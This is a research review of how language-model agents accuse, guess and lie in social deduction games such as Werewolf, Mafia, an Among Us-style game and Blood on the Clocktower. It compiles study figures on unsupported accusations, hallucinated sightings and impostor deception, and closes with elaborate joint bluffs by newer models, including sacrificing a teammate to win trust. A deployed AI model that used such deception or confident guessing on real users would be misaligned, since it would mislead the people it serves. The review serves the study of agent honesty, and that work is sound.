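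For habits that recur across games, researchers could use counts instead of judgement. "Elif has been very quiet" may be worthless as evidence, as it was on the ship, or it may be a real clue if the models playing the werewolves tend to say less. A researcher can't tell which from the log of a single game, but with thousands of games could count how often quiet players turned out to be werewolves and work out how strongly to suspect a player for being quiet.

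## How often do agents accuse without support?

The most direct figures come from Yuan and colleagues, who ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each game, one model played all five Geese, and the same model or one of the other two played the Duck. Each of the nine pairings played 30 games, from the same 30 starting conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models, so these figures are for an earlier generation of agents.

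### Two results from the same games

For the same games, the unsupported share of accusations fell from 53.5% in the first version of the study to 11.5% in the revised one because the revision stopped counting testimony-derived accusations as failures. In the revised version, 45.0% of accusations were directly observed, 43.4% were testimony-derived and 11.5% were strictly unsupported. The last two groups total 54.9%, slightly more than the original 53.5%, probably because the revision pooled all accusations instead of averaging across games.

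The 11.5% figure is a share of all accusations, including the many that repeated a name, so it understates how often first accusers lacked support. An accusation that introduces a name must be either directly observed or strictly unsupported. Those two groups make up 56.5% of all accusations, and some of the directly observed ones also repeated a name. Therefore, at least one in five accusations that introduced a name (11.5/56.5) came from a player with no first-hand basis.

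Some of the repeated accusations must have started with these players, as Anna's would if she repeated what Dev said about Elif. If players repeated names equally often whether or not the first accuser had a first-hand basis, about a fifth of the testimony-derived accusations, or 9% of all accusations, would have started with a player like Dev. Adding the strictly unsupported accusations would bring the share with no first-hand basis at any point to roughly 20%. This rough estimate would be too high if agents were more willing to repeat a name when the first accuser described a sighting.

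The abstract of the revised version can also mislead. It states that "even the strongest agent" gets 15.1% of its checkable spatial claims wrong and that 11.5% of accusations are strictly unsupported, but both figures are for all three models combined. The strongest crew was GPT-5.5, whose Geese won 81.1% of their games. Its figures are slightly worse, at 16.4% and 12.1%.

### Differences between models and pairings

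The table gives the results for each pairing, in percent. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Geese | Duck | Unsupported, first version | Directly observed | Testimony-derived | Strictly unsupported | Accusation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 57.8 | 41.3 | 51.0 | 7.7 [2.5, 15.7] | 43.6 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 47.9 | 50.3 | 41.3 | 8.5 [4.7, 12.6] | 47.4 |
| GPT | GPT | 52.6 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 10.9 [7.3, 14.8] | 37.2 |
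| Claude | Gemini | 45.3 | 45.9 | 39.2 | 14.9 [8.2, 22.4] | 29.6 |
| Claude | GPT | 56.6 | 40.8 | 50.4 | 8.8 [4.8, 12.8] | 43.8 |
| Gemini | Claude | 51.8 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 12.2 [8.9, 15.7] | 44.3 |
| Gemini | GPT | 58.9 | 43.4 | 41.2 | 15.4 [10.8, 20.8] | 51.0 |
| GPT | Claude | 60.8 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 16.2 [10.7, 22.2] | 53.8 |
| GPT | Gemini | 50.1 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 9.6 [6.4, 12.7] | 48.8 |

The new definition changed the order of the pairings as well as the size of the rates. The all-Claude games had the third-highest rate in the first version, at 57.8%, and the lowest in the revised version, at 7.7%. Only 41.3% of these agents' accusations were based on direct observation, one of the lowest shares in the table. But 51.0% were derived from testimony, more than in any other pairing, and the new definition no longer counts these as unsupported.

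When Claude's Geese faced Gemini's Duck, they had the lowest rate in the first version, at 45.3%, but they have the third-highest strict rate, at 14.9%. The change in averaging matters here too, because pooling the accusations puts the share without a first-hand basis at 54.1%, close to the overall figure. The pairing was probably never as unusual as it first appeared.

Thirty games per pairing is also a small sample. To estimate the uncertainty, Yuan and colleagues drew 30 starting conditions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated each pairing's rate from the games that began with those conditions. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval for each rate. The interval for the all-Claude games runs from 2.5% to 15.7% and overlaps with the interval for every other pairing.

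Combining the three pairings in which a model played the Geese gives 90 games per model and narrower intervals. The strict rate is 9.6% [6.6, 12.7] for Claude, 12.2% [9.6, 14.9] for Gemini and 12.1% [9.2, 14.9] for GPT. These figures do not support a ranking, because Claude's interval includes the estimates for the other two models. Under the first version's definition, the rates were even closer together, at 53.2% for Claude, 52.9% for Gemini and 54.5% for GPT.

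The evidence that the opponent's model matters is slightly stronger. The strict rate was between 7.7% and 10.9% when one model played every seat, and between 8.8% and 16.2% when the Duck ran on a different model from the Geese. In five of the six mixed pairings, the rate was higher than when the same Geese faced a Duck of their own model. The exception was GPT's Geese against Gemini's Duck, where the rate was 9.6%, compared with 10.9% against GPT's Duck.

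Even this pattern is uncertain. The intervals overlap, and the mixed games differ from the others in only one of the six players, the Duck. The Duck might provoke more baseless accusations from the Geese or, if its own accusations count, make more of them itself. Separate rates for Geese and Ducks would help settle this.

### How often the accusations were right

The average accuracy across the nine pairings is 44%, so fewer than half of all accusations named the Duck.

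This is better than the 25% expected from a random guess among four suspects, the usual number at a first meeting. But the chance of guessing correctly depends on how many players are still alive. It is 20% if somebody calls an emergency meeting before anyone has died, 33% with four players left and 50% with three.

For some pairings, therefore, 25% is too low a baseline. When GPT's Geese faced Claude's Duck, every game had one meeting, and the Duck killed an average of 1.5 Geese per game. The Geese won 28 of the 30 games, and most games ended at that meeting, so nearly all of the killings must have come before it. A random accusation at that meeting would have been right almost 30% of the time, still far below the actual accuracy of 53.8%.

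The Duck's accusations are always wrong, so including any of them would shift the figures in the opposite direction. If a fifth of all accusations came from the Duck, an overall accuracy of 44% would mean that the Geese's accusations were right 55% of the time.

The lowest figure, 29.6% for Claude's Geese against Gemini's Duck, has an interval of 18.0% to 41.9%, so these accusations may have been no better than guesses. However, 29.6% may understate their accuracy. Only 52.0% of these Geese's checkable claims were true on average, even though just 11.7% of their claims about locations and sightings were wrong. One possible explanation is that games without any usable claims counted as zero in the averages.

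Across the nine pairings, accuracy shows no clear relationship with support. GPT's Geese had the highest accuracy and the highest strict rate when they faced Claude's Duck. Claude's Geese had almost as high a strict rate against Gemini's Duck, but the lowest accuracy. Nine pairings are too few to rule out a relationship, and averages for whole pairings could easily hide one. Comparing supported and unsupported accusations within the same games would be more informative. If the two were equally accurate, either the agents would be drawing good conclusions from other players' stories or the test for a first-hand basis would be a poor guide to evidence.

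### Other games and newer models

Studies of other games use different categories, so their figures are hard to compare with these. Some researchers identify accusations without checking the evidence behind them. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 seven-player games of Werewolf between agents running on open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,224 messages in the daytime discussions in which a player voiced a suspicion or made a direct accusation, about six per game. Checking these for first-hand evidence would reveal little, because ordinary villagers in Werewolf never have any.

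Other classifications mix accusations with different kinds of speech. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2, an older and much weaker model. They sorted utterances by the speaker's aim. One category, for statements that present something as true, includes accusations as well as sightings and denials. Another, for attempts to get listeners to do something, would presumably include "let's vote Red out", which amounts to an accusation. Nearly everything the agents said fell into the second category, so the counts cannot show how many accusations they made or how many had support.

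Rates for false statements are easier to find. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) found false claims about the game's history in 103 of 1,121 Avalon messages (9.2%) from an agent based on Llama 3.1. This is closest to the 15.1% rate of spatial hallucination in Yuan and colleagues' games. The check excludes opinions such as "Luka seems trustworthy", as well as any claim about a player's behaviour or reliability during the first discussion, because nothing has happened yet to support one. Those early claims would be some of the clearest examples of unsupported statements.

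*MafiaScope* (2026) recorded what players outside the Mafia privately thought everyone's role was in 30 Russian-language games between agents running on a DeepSeek model. In the opening round, 91.6% of their answers were "Unknown", so they did acknowledge privately that they had little to go on. Later they became overconfident. Among 722 judgements given with at least 80% confidence, the average confidence was 89.6%, but only 61.4% were correct. An agent this overconfident may well state an accusation too strongly even when it has some evidence. However, these judgements cover every role, including innocent ones, and the agents did not necessarily voice them.

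The accusations based on direct observation in Yuan and colleagues' games may not be much better founded than the rest. In *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five crew members and two impostors move around a grid and vote without any discussion, so the crew must rely on what they have seen. Six open models chose an impostor in 29.9% of their votes on average, while random votes would have been right 33% of the time. But these models were weaker than the ones Yuan and colleagues tested, and votes differ from accusations.

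Newer models may use evidence better. Yang and colleagues also had six closed models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, read the recorded Werewolf games from a villager's viewpoint and rate players from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). On average, they rated werewolves 2.01 points higher than villagers, compared with a gap of 1.31 points for the largest open models in the study, which had 30 to 120 billion parameters. But the closed models only observed the games, and a model that judges players more accurately may still accuse somebody on weak evidence when it has to speak in a meeting.

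### How people compare

People frequently accuse each other in these games, often with little evidence. In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2022) transcribed 199 recorded games, nearly all of them One Night Ultimate Werewolf, and had people label each of the 26,647 utterances. They counted 3,499 accusations (13.1% of utterances) and 2,229 utterances that offered evidence (8.4%), or about three accusations for every two offers of evidence.

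This ratio does not measure how many accusations were unsupported. A player may offer evidence to clear somebody, as in an example from Lai and colleagues: "If you swapped these two, he is not the werewolf." One piece of evidence may also support several accusations, and a player may have a good reason without mentioning it. The accusation category also includes any claim that somebody has a specific role or is following a strategy. Trained annotators agreed only moderately well about both categories.

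*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* comes closer to a human baseline because it labels statements from some of the same recordings by what the speaker knew at the time. A statement is true if it agrees with that knowledge, false if it contradicts it, and neutral if that knowledge cannot settle it. Of 89 accusations by novices, 88.8% were neutral, 7.9% true and 3.4% false. Of 104 accusations by more experienced players, whose games came from YouTube, 68.3% were neutral, 19.2% true and 12.5% false.

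The rates of unsupported accusation for people and agents are hard to compare because the tests are very different. Between 81% and 92% of people's accusations went beyond or against what they knew, while about 55% of the agents' accusations lacked a first-hand basis. An agent's accusation passes the first-hand test if the agent may have seen the target, whereas a person's accusation counts as true only if the speaker's knowledge settles the matter. "I think Paul is suspicious" counts as neutral, however good the reasons for it. Many players in One Night Ultimate Werewolf also learn nothing about anyone else during the night. A language model labelled the people's accusations, too, and in a check of 5% of the data it agreed with human judgement 87.8% of the time.

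Studies comparing people and agents in the same game have focused on other skills. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) tests how accurately a language model can identify the Mafia from human and model-written game transcripts, which measures how well the Mafia hide. In *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), people on the village side of Werewolf chose a werewolf in 76.7% of their votes. The Geese in Yuan and colleagues' games voted for the Duck at a similar rate, 72.7%, although the two games have different rules and numbers of impostors.

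Voting accuracy is a poor guide to how carefully players accuse. To find out whether people accuse more carefully than agents do, researchers would need to have people play the same six-player game and check their speeches against the log in the same way. Yuan and colleagues have released both the game and the checking software, so another team could run that experiment.

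## Why do innocent players accuse without evidence?

An impostor gains whenever the crew turns against an innocent member, so it has a clear motive to make baseless accusations. A crew member has no such motive, because accusing an innocent player helps the impostor if the others act on it. Yet the Goose that had met nobody during the round still named Bob, right after admitting that it could not directly accuse anyone.

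Innocent agents may accuse without evidence because they are under pressure to name somebody. That pressure might come from the rules of the game, the researchers' instructions or the way developers train language models. Or the agents may think they have evidence, because they misreport what they saw or read too much into how others behave. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different behaviour.

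### Voting before there is evidence

In the simplest version of Mafia, ordinary players get no private evidence but must still vote somebody out every day. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) showed in *Mafia* that their best strategy is to draw lots. All players announce a number at the same moment, then divide the sum by the number of players. The remainder determines which player everyone votes for. The impostors can't steer the result as long as one innocent player chooses its number at random. No other method works better for the innocent players, because the impostors could follow it just as innocent players would until the impostors were in the majority.

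The argument for drawing lots assumes that impostors never give themselves away by how they talk or vote. Drawing lots is also a weak strategy. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, about 64 impostors had an even chance of beating the rest of a town of 10,000. If the town has a single detective, who secretly checks one player per round, the impostors need to make up a fixed share of the town, however large it is, to have a comparable chance. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) points out that the main theorem about group sizes without detectives fails under its stated conditions, but the argument for drawing lots doesn't depend on that theorem.

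Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived the exact odds for small groups. With one impostor, a random vote each day and a killing each night, the impostor wins only if every vote eliminates someone else. The probability of this is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, with four players and about 41% with nine. The five extra innocent players help the impostor because the impostor does better with an odd number of players than with an even number.

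In Migdał's game, play continues until one side is gone, and a vote removes someone every day. In the game by Yuan and colleagues, the Duck (the impostor) wins once it equals the Geese (the crew) in number, and players may skip the vote. The same method shows when voting without evidence makes sense under these rules. Suppose five players are alive, nobody knows anything, and the impostor kills once between meetings. If the players draw lots to decide whom to vote out, they have a 1/5 chance of catching the impostor. If they fail, four players remain, the impostor kills one of them, and the last three draw lots with a 1/3 chance of success. The crew's overall chance is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15, or 47%. If the five players skip the first vote instead, the crew's chance is 33% at best.

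With four players alive, the crew should skip the vote. Drawing lots would catch the impostor 25% of the time, and a miss would leave three players, so the next killing would end the game. If they skip, the impostor kills a crew member and the remaining three players have a 1/3 chance of choosing correctly.

Waiting is worth more than this in the actual game because the Geese can also win by finishing their tasks or surviving until time runs out. A vote without evidence can still be reasonable, especially at a first meeting, when five players are usually alive.

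Even if a vote was worthwhile, Dev didn't need to accuse anyone. He could have told the meeting that nobody knew anything and proposed drawing lots. By naming Elif, he implied that she was more likely than the others to be guilty, and he gave Frank the chance to join in and steer the vote, which drawing lots would have prevented. If agents make baseless accusations because a vote is worthwhile, they should make fewer with four players alive than with five. Researchers could check this in the public logs.

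Werewolf players face the same pressure on the first day. Foaster, whose benchmark has models from 2025 play Werewolf against one another, says players have "little firm ground" when the day opens. It added an election for mayor to give them some speeches and votes to discuss.

### What the instructions ask for

Yuan and colleagues let players skip a vote. They tell Geese to vote on evidence and to skip if there is "genuinely no strong suspect", because a wrong vote helps the Ducks. The Geese rarely took the advice to skip, abstaining in 0% to 15.2% of their votes, depending on the pairing. Claude's Geese skipped about 1% of the time on average, GPT's 5% and Gemini's 11%.

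A low skip rate is reasonable if the discussion turns up a strong suspect, but about 27% of the votes Geese cast went to other Geese. False claims may have misled some of these voters, and even a careful player will sometimes be wrong. Still, with so many mistakes, the Geese probably should have skipped more often.

The models that skipped more votes weren't more careful about accusing. Gemini's Geese abstained the most, yet 12.2% of accusations in their games were strictly unsupported, compared with 9.6% in the games of Claude's Geese, which almost never abstained. With only three models, this could be chance, but an agent willing to skip a vote may still be quick to name a suspect.

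Some of the instructions may encourage baseless accusations. Late speakers, for example, are told to suggest whom to vote for, with skipping only as a fallback. Every living player also gets a turn in each round of discussion, even if it has nothing to add. The Goose that named Bob had apparently given its report already, and it began this later turn by saying that it was "still in the same spot info-wise".

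Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, demand a judgement more directly. Their Werewolf players may abstain from voting, but before every speech and vote, each agent must guess every other player's role. It must also rate its confidence from 5 to 10, so it cannot answer that it has no idea. The program then uses these answers to sort what the other players said into potential truths and potential falsehoods, so a baseless guess can affect how the agent treats everything it hears afterwards.

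Agents do admit ignorance when the format lets them. In the opening round of the *MafiaScope* games, nearly all of their private answers about other players' roles were "Unknown". *MafiaScope* used a different game and a different model, and the agents gave these answers privately rather than in speeches. But the result suggests that the way researchers ask for a judgement affects whether agents give one.

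No one has yet varied the instructions in the game by Yuan and colleagues while keeping everything else the same. All three models received identical prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why one model accuses more carefully than another, but they could explain why all three make baseless accusations at similar rates.

The existing logs allow a rough check of whether the advice works. If it does, Geese that speak early should make fewer accusations without a first-hand basis than Geese that speak late. The strict share would be misleading here because late speakers pass the strict test more easily. But late speakers also have more testimony to reason from, so a conclusive test would require new games without the advice.

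### A trained habit of guessing

Innocent players may accuse without evidence because language models already tend to guess before the game begins. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing a hard exam. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, students should always guess, since even a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer instead lost the student a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the student should leave the question blank.

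When a model learns to predict text, it will sometimes produce a plausible falsehood that it cannot tell from a fact. These errors persist because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers therefore end up with models that are good at taking tests and guess when they are unsure.

Human ratings may reinforce the habit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can score higher by making something up than by admitting that it doesn't know. Yet *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models judge their own uncertainty reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. An agent may therefore be able to recognise that it has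 no evidence and still name a suspect, as the Goose did with Bob.

The habit of guessing would be harmful in a meeting, because a wrong answer can lose the crew a member. The meeting with four players alive is a good test for this habit. A player who works out the odds will want to skip the vote, while one who guesses out of habit will probably name somebody, just as it would with five alive.

Comparing models would provide another test. If the habit carries over from factual questions to accusations, Geese running on a model that usually guesses at facts it hasn't learned should make far more baseless accusations than Geese running on one that usually answers "I don't know". Equal rates would count against this explanation. The rates might well be equal, because deciding whom to suspect in a meeting takes judgement rather than recall of a known answer.

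### Sightings that never happened

An agent might also accuse Frank because it wrongly thinks it saw him near the body. Among the Geese's checkable claims about locations and sightings, 15.1% were false. In one game, a Goose told the meeting that it had seen Diana alive in the security room and watched her leave for the weapons room, although she was already dead at that point. Such an error makes the killing seem later than it was, which can lead players to suspect the wrong player.

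At every step, Yuan and colleagues give the agent a record of the rooms it has been in, the players it has met and the movements it has witnessed. An agent that reports a false sighting has therefore misread or misstated information it still had, rather than simply forgotten it.

Claude's Geese made the fewest false claims of this kind (11.5%), and the strict share in their games was also the lowest. Gemini's Geese (17.3%) and GPT's (16.4%) had higher rates of both. This fits the idea that false sightings lead to baseless accusations, but the correlation between the two rates is only about 0.36 across the nine pairings, which could easily be chance with so few.

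Yuan and colleagues also ran another 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every seat, from the same starting conditions as before, but removed the two pictures and left the agents with only the written summary. False claims about locations and sightings rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, yet baseless accusations became less common, with the strict share falling from 10.9% to 7.5%. This suggests that such errors are not the main cause of baseless accusations.

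That counts against a simple link between the two, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. The share of accusations based on direct observation also fell, from 45.9% to 43.3%, while the share based on testimony rose from 43.2% to 49.2%. The share without a first-hand basis therefore rose slightly, from 54.1% to 56.7%. The agents more often repeated names that others had raised, and less often introduced suspects they had not seen. The fall in the strict share may also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the original games alone runs from 7.3% to 14.8%.

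The experiment mainly removed the map of the ship, since the written summary already covers what the agent can see in its own room. Without the map, the agents planned their movements less efficiently, but they still had a record of whom they had met. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if agents lost track of the other players.

A more informative test would count the individual speeches in which a Goose accuses a player it also falsely claims to have seen. If there were few such speeches, false sightings could explain few baseless accusations. They cannot explain all of them in any case, because the Goose that named Bob did not claim to have seen anyone.

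### Silence, haste and other cues

Dev accused Elif because she was quiet. Being quiet was not evidence of guilt on the ship, but Dev may have thought it was. Agents might make baseless accusations because they mistake superficial behaviour for a sign of guilt, even if they are otherwise willing to admit what they don't know.

Shindo and colleagues used key words to sort the reasons that crew members gave for 64,184 votes in their game without discussion. In 62.8% of the votes, the agent relied on weak cues, such as a player moving erratically, standing still or being near a body. In 15.7%, it said that it had no evidence or was choosing arbitrarily. The agent cited something concrete, such as witnessing a killing, in only 12.5% of the votes, and the remaining 9% fitted none of these groups.

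Agents also relied on superficial cues to clear players. In 46.7% of the votes, the voter gave at least one impostor a trust score of 0.7 or more out of 1. A typical reason was that the player had completed tasks consistently, which an impostor can fake.

It is hard to tell whether the weak cues helped. Votes based on them were right 43.9% of the time, compared with 32.8% for votes where the agent admitted a lack of evidence. But the cue-based votes may have come later in the game, when agents have more behaviour to point to and fewer players to choose from, so even a random vote is more likely to be right. The accuracy figures are also unreliable, because Shindo and colleagues give the overall rate as 29.9%, 40.2% and 43.1% in different places.

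It is also unclear where the cues came from. The voting instructions list erratic movement as suspicious, along with being near a body and making false accusations, so agents that cited erratic movement may have been following these instructions. They may also have drawn on knowledge of Among Us, though the evidence for this is slight. The game by Shindo and colleagues has no vents, yet 164 of the reasons given by crew members and impostors matched the word "vent". Some of these may have been accidental matches with words like "prevent", but any real mentions of vents must have come from outside the game.

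Foaster's published Werewolf transcripts contain clearer examples. In one game, the seer revealed its role on the first day. A villager running on the model Kimi-K2 insisted that no real seer would do this so early, and the village voted the seer out. In another, a seer correctly accused the mayor of being a werewolf. An innocent player running on Grok 4 found the accusation "opportunistic and agenda-driven" and said it was 70% confident in voting against the seer.

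Staying hidden at first is reasonable advice for a seer, but a player who ignores it is not necessarily lying. To judge whether an early claim is suspicious, a villager would need to know how often real seers make one compared with werewolves pretending to be seers. The villager in the first game treated the advice alone as enough to decide.

Models have probably learned such rules from people. Some of Foaster's agents call the innocent side "town" and talk of "bussing", which means turning on one's own partner to look innocent. Both terms are slang from human Mafia games, so the models must have learned them in training unless the prompts supplied them. But human players also ask for proof, and so do the agents. One villager asked for "examples, not vibes" after two werewolves accused a player of vague "posturing".

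Foaster picked these extracts to illustrate how each model plays, so they can't show how common such reasoning is. Researchers could measure this by taking the transcript of a meeting, shortening Elif's speeches without removing any information, and asking agents what they would say next. If the agents accused her no more often than before, her brevity would not be the cause of their suspicion. The researchers could then repeat the test with neutral names for the game and its roles. If agents no longer suspected quiet players, they probably learned this suspicion from games like Werewolf.

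### Telling the explanations apart

The rules alone cannot explain the baseless accusations in the games by Yuan and colleagues, because a Goose with no evidence could say so and skip the vote. False sightings are also unlikely to be the main cause, because Geese made baseless accusations even in games without pictures, and some accusers said they had seen nobody. The data cannot yet separate the effects of the instructions, a habit of guessing and a tendency to be swayed by superficial cues. Every Goose received the same instructions, nobody has compared models known to differ in how readily they guess, and the program that extracts accusations does not record the reasons for them.

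Researchers could separate the possible explanations by stopping a game just before a Goose has to speak. They would choose or write a meeting in which this Goose has seen nobody and the other players have given equally plausible accounts. Any accusation would then be baseless, so nobody would have to judge the evidence. They would have the model generate the next speech many times, shuffle the names to rule out a preference for a particular name, and change one feature of the meeting at a time.

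If the accusations stopped once the researchers removed the advice to suggest a vote, the instructions would be the cause. If agents named somebody just as often with four players alive as with five, and the models that guess most on factual questions also made the most accusations, a habit of guessing would be the better explanation. If agents mostly named whichever player had said least, they would be relying on silence as a cue. The causes may also reinforce each other. An agent might ignore a quiet player until the instructions ask for a suspect, and then name that player. The researchers would therefore have to change some of these features together as well as one at a time.

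## Why do impostors accuse, and can a lie be told from a mistake?

Frank had killed Ben himself, so he knew Elif was innocent when he backed the accusation against her. Innocent players may accuse without evidence out of habit or because they misread weak cues, but an impostor has a clear motive, since any vote that goes to somebody else keeps it in the game.

The vote against Elif also brought Frank closer to winning. With five players alive, he needed three more kills to equal the crew in number, and after the others voted her out he needed only two. Killing is risky because somebody may walk in, and a Duck in the game by Yuan and colleagues must wait five time steps after each kill. A wrong vote removes a crew member without that risk or wait.

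Accusing Elif did Frank no harm at the time. It would hurt him only if the others worked out that he had done it in bad faith, and that risk depends on how much he says. Nobody can disprove "I agree, she's been quiet", but if he claims to have seen Elif leave storage, anyone who was with her can contradict him. An accusation without evidence is therefore safer for an impostor than one with invented evidence, though less persuasive. Yuan and colleagues also advise the Duck to vote with the larger group when the meeting is split, so a Duck that follows the advice will often vote against a player whom a Goose named first.

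Human impostors have the same motive. *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) describes human games of Mafia in which the Mafia benefited when players were wrong about who its members were, while bystanders benefited when players were right. A Mafia member might invent a motive for someone they knew was innocent.

### Why listeners should discount cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and nothing binds the speaker to the truth. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a speaker who knows something that a listener needs for a decision affecting them both. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn from the speaker's message, and if their interests are far enough apart, a sensible listener learns nothing.

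Suppose there are two impostors, and Anna knows that Frank is one and that his partner is either Carla or Dev. She asks him which. If she votes for whomever he names, he will name the innocent one. If she votes for the other, he will name his partner. In the only stable outcome, which game theorists call babbling, his answer gives her no information, for example because he names each of them half the time regardless of who his partner is.

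Jin and colleagues find a similar outcome in their three-player game with two werewolves and a Robber. Without discussion, the Robber swaps cards with one of the werewolves at random, votes for that player and always wins. The same strategies remain stable when the players can talk, provided everyone ignores what the others say. Talk can change the result if it alters the werewolves' beliefs, but the Robber can do no better than it did without discussion.

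In an ordinary meeting, Anna does not know who the impostor is, and most speakers are on her side, so an accusation gives her some evidence. Suppose she thinks Carla, Dev, Elif and Frank each have a 25% chance of being the impostor, and Dev accuses Elif. She thinks an innocent Dev would accuse somebody in 40% of meetings, and that half of those accusations would be right and the wrong ones would be spread evenly over the other three players. She thinks a guilty Dev would accuse just as often but pick one of the four innocent players at random. The probability that Elif is the impostor then rises to 46%, while Dev's falls slightly to 23% and Carla's and Frank's fall to 15% each. If Anna had been certain that Dev was innocent, Elif's probability would have risen to 60%.

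Now suppose a guilty Dev would accuse somebody in every meeting. After the same accusation, the chance of being the impostor is 43% for Dev and 34% for Elif, so Anna should suspect the accuser more than the accused. An impostor therefore does better by accusing about as often as the crew do, and in much the same way. Innocent players who accuse without evidence harm their side both by misleading the vote and by making an impostor's baseless accusations look normal.

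Human impostors do not always succeed in imitating innocent players. *Putting the Con in Context* describes games in which the Mafia, usually two players, made 17.5 utterances per game between them, or nearly nine each, while bystanders made about four each. Some of the gap may come from the Mafia's private talk at night, and bystanders also tend to die sooner, which gives them less time to talk. But if the Mafia also talked more during daytime discussion, silence in those games was a sign of innocence, and Dev was wrong to treat it as a sign of guilt.

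### How agents lie

In the games by Yuan and colleagues, 22.1% of the Duck's checkable claims were false. The rate was 19.8% when Claude played the Duck, 22.0% for GPT and 24.5% for Gemini, with overlapping confidence intervals. Changing the model that extracts the claims made a bigger difference than changing the model that plays the Duck. In the all-GPT games, using a different extractor raised the rate from 20.5% to 30.0%.

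The overall rate of 22.1% is probably too low. When Claude's Duck faced GPT's Geese, the percentages of its claims that were true and false added up to 100%, but in the all-Claude games they added up to 50%. This would happen if the Duck made no checkable claim in half of those games and each such game counted as zero in the average. Leaving out such games would raise the overall rate to about 26%.

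Yuan and colleagues call the Duck's lies crude because only 1.3% of its deceptive claims were near misses. But under their rules, only a claim about a length of time can be a near miss. If the Duck says a real sighting happened in a different part of the round, the program marks the claim as simply false, even though the lie is fairly subtle. The Duck can also mislead without making a false claim, by telling the truth about its route and leaving out the killing.

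Players may find it hard to disprove a lie that is easy to disprove from the engine log. One Duck told the meeting that it had passed through security and that Eve was alive there around tick 12. It asked why it would admit to that if it had killed her. Eve was already dead by then, but a Goose could have refuted the claim only if it had known when she died.

Two studies of Among Us reach almost opposite conclusions about how impostors deceive. Both distinguish falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (being vague). Milkowski and Weninger classed 91.2% of deceptive utterances as equivocation and 2.2% as falsification. Across 192 games in *Lies We Can See*, falsification made up about 92% of the verbal deception that the judge model found, and equivocation made up 1.4%.

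The two studies probably disagree largely because they treat accusations differently. The most common kind of verbal deception in *Lies We Can See* was the counter-accusation, with 1,610 cases, or more than eight per game. It counts as falsification because the impostor knows that the player it accuses is innocent. Milkowski and Weninger's agents mostly made suggestions about what to do, and a classifier could easily label "let's vote Red out" as vague. Milkowski and Weninger also had no category for honest statements, and they report proportions for crew members as well as impostors. Some of what they call equivocation may therefore be ordinary vague talk.

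The agents also differed. Milkowski and Weninger used only Llama 3.2, while the 192 games used GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B. Half of the impostor set-ups in those games included deception tactics with worked examples.

Neither study shows that lying wins games. Milkowski and Weninger found that no type of deception predicted victory. In *Lies We Can See*, impostors that made more counter-accusations won slightly more often (a correlation of 0.16), but winning correlated much more strongly with killing when no witness was around (0.43). Across the three best and three worst impostor models, counter-accusations correlated negatively with winning, though the two groups made almost the same number per game (7.2 and 7.6). The crew won 98 of the 192 games by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors, so impostors seldom lost because they lied badly.

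In *WOLF*, eight agents play Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the facts, diverted attention or made something up. The other players judge the same statement and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1. Over 100 games, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, and the other players' judgements were right 52% of the time.

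The detailed results, which cover 324 statements, do not fit these figures. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and villagers labelled 107 of their 150 (71%), although villagers had no reason to mislead anyone. A villager may have reported an omission when it kept a doubt to itself. Because the rates differ so little between the two sides, the labels cannot measure how much werewolves lie. They are also a poor test of detection. Speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements as deceptive, so a player that called every statement deceptive would have been right far more often than these agents were.

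### Joint bluffs by newer models

In more recent games, impostors plan much more elaborate deceptions. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special role. The evil players know one another and can talk in private. They win if their leader, the Demon, survives while they kill off the good team. One model plays the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) rates about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which means it wins about 92% of their games.

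In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was posing as the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player then used his power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. The good players trusted the Demon for the rest of the game, and the evil team won.

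The Demon's accusation was true, so it would improve the evil team's accusation accuracy even though the evidence was invented. It also worked because giving up a teammate seems like a large sacrifice for an evil player, although this teammate was almost as useful dead as alive.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6, and the village had correctly identified the Demon. An evil player who would become the new Demon if the current one died joined in the accusation. He proposed that if the Demon's execution did not end the game, the village should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and executing him would make the evil team win, but he accepted the deal.

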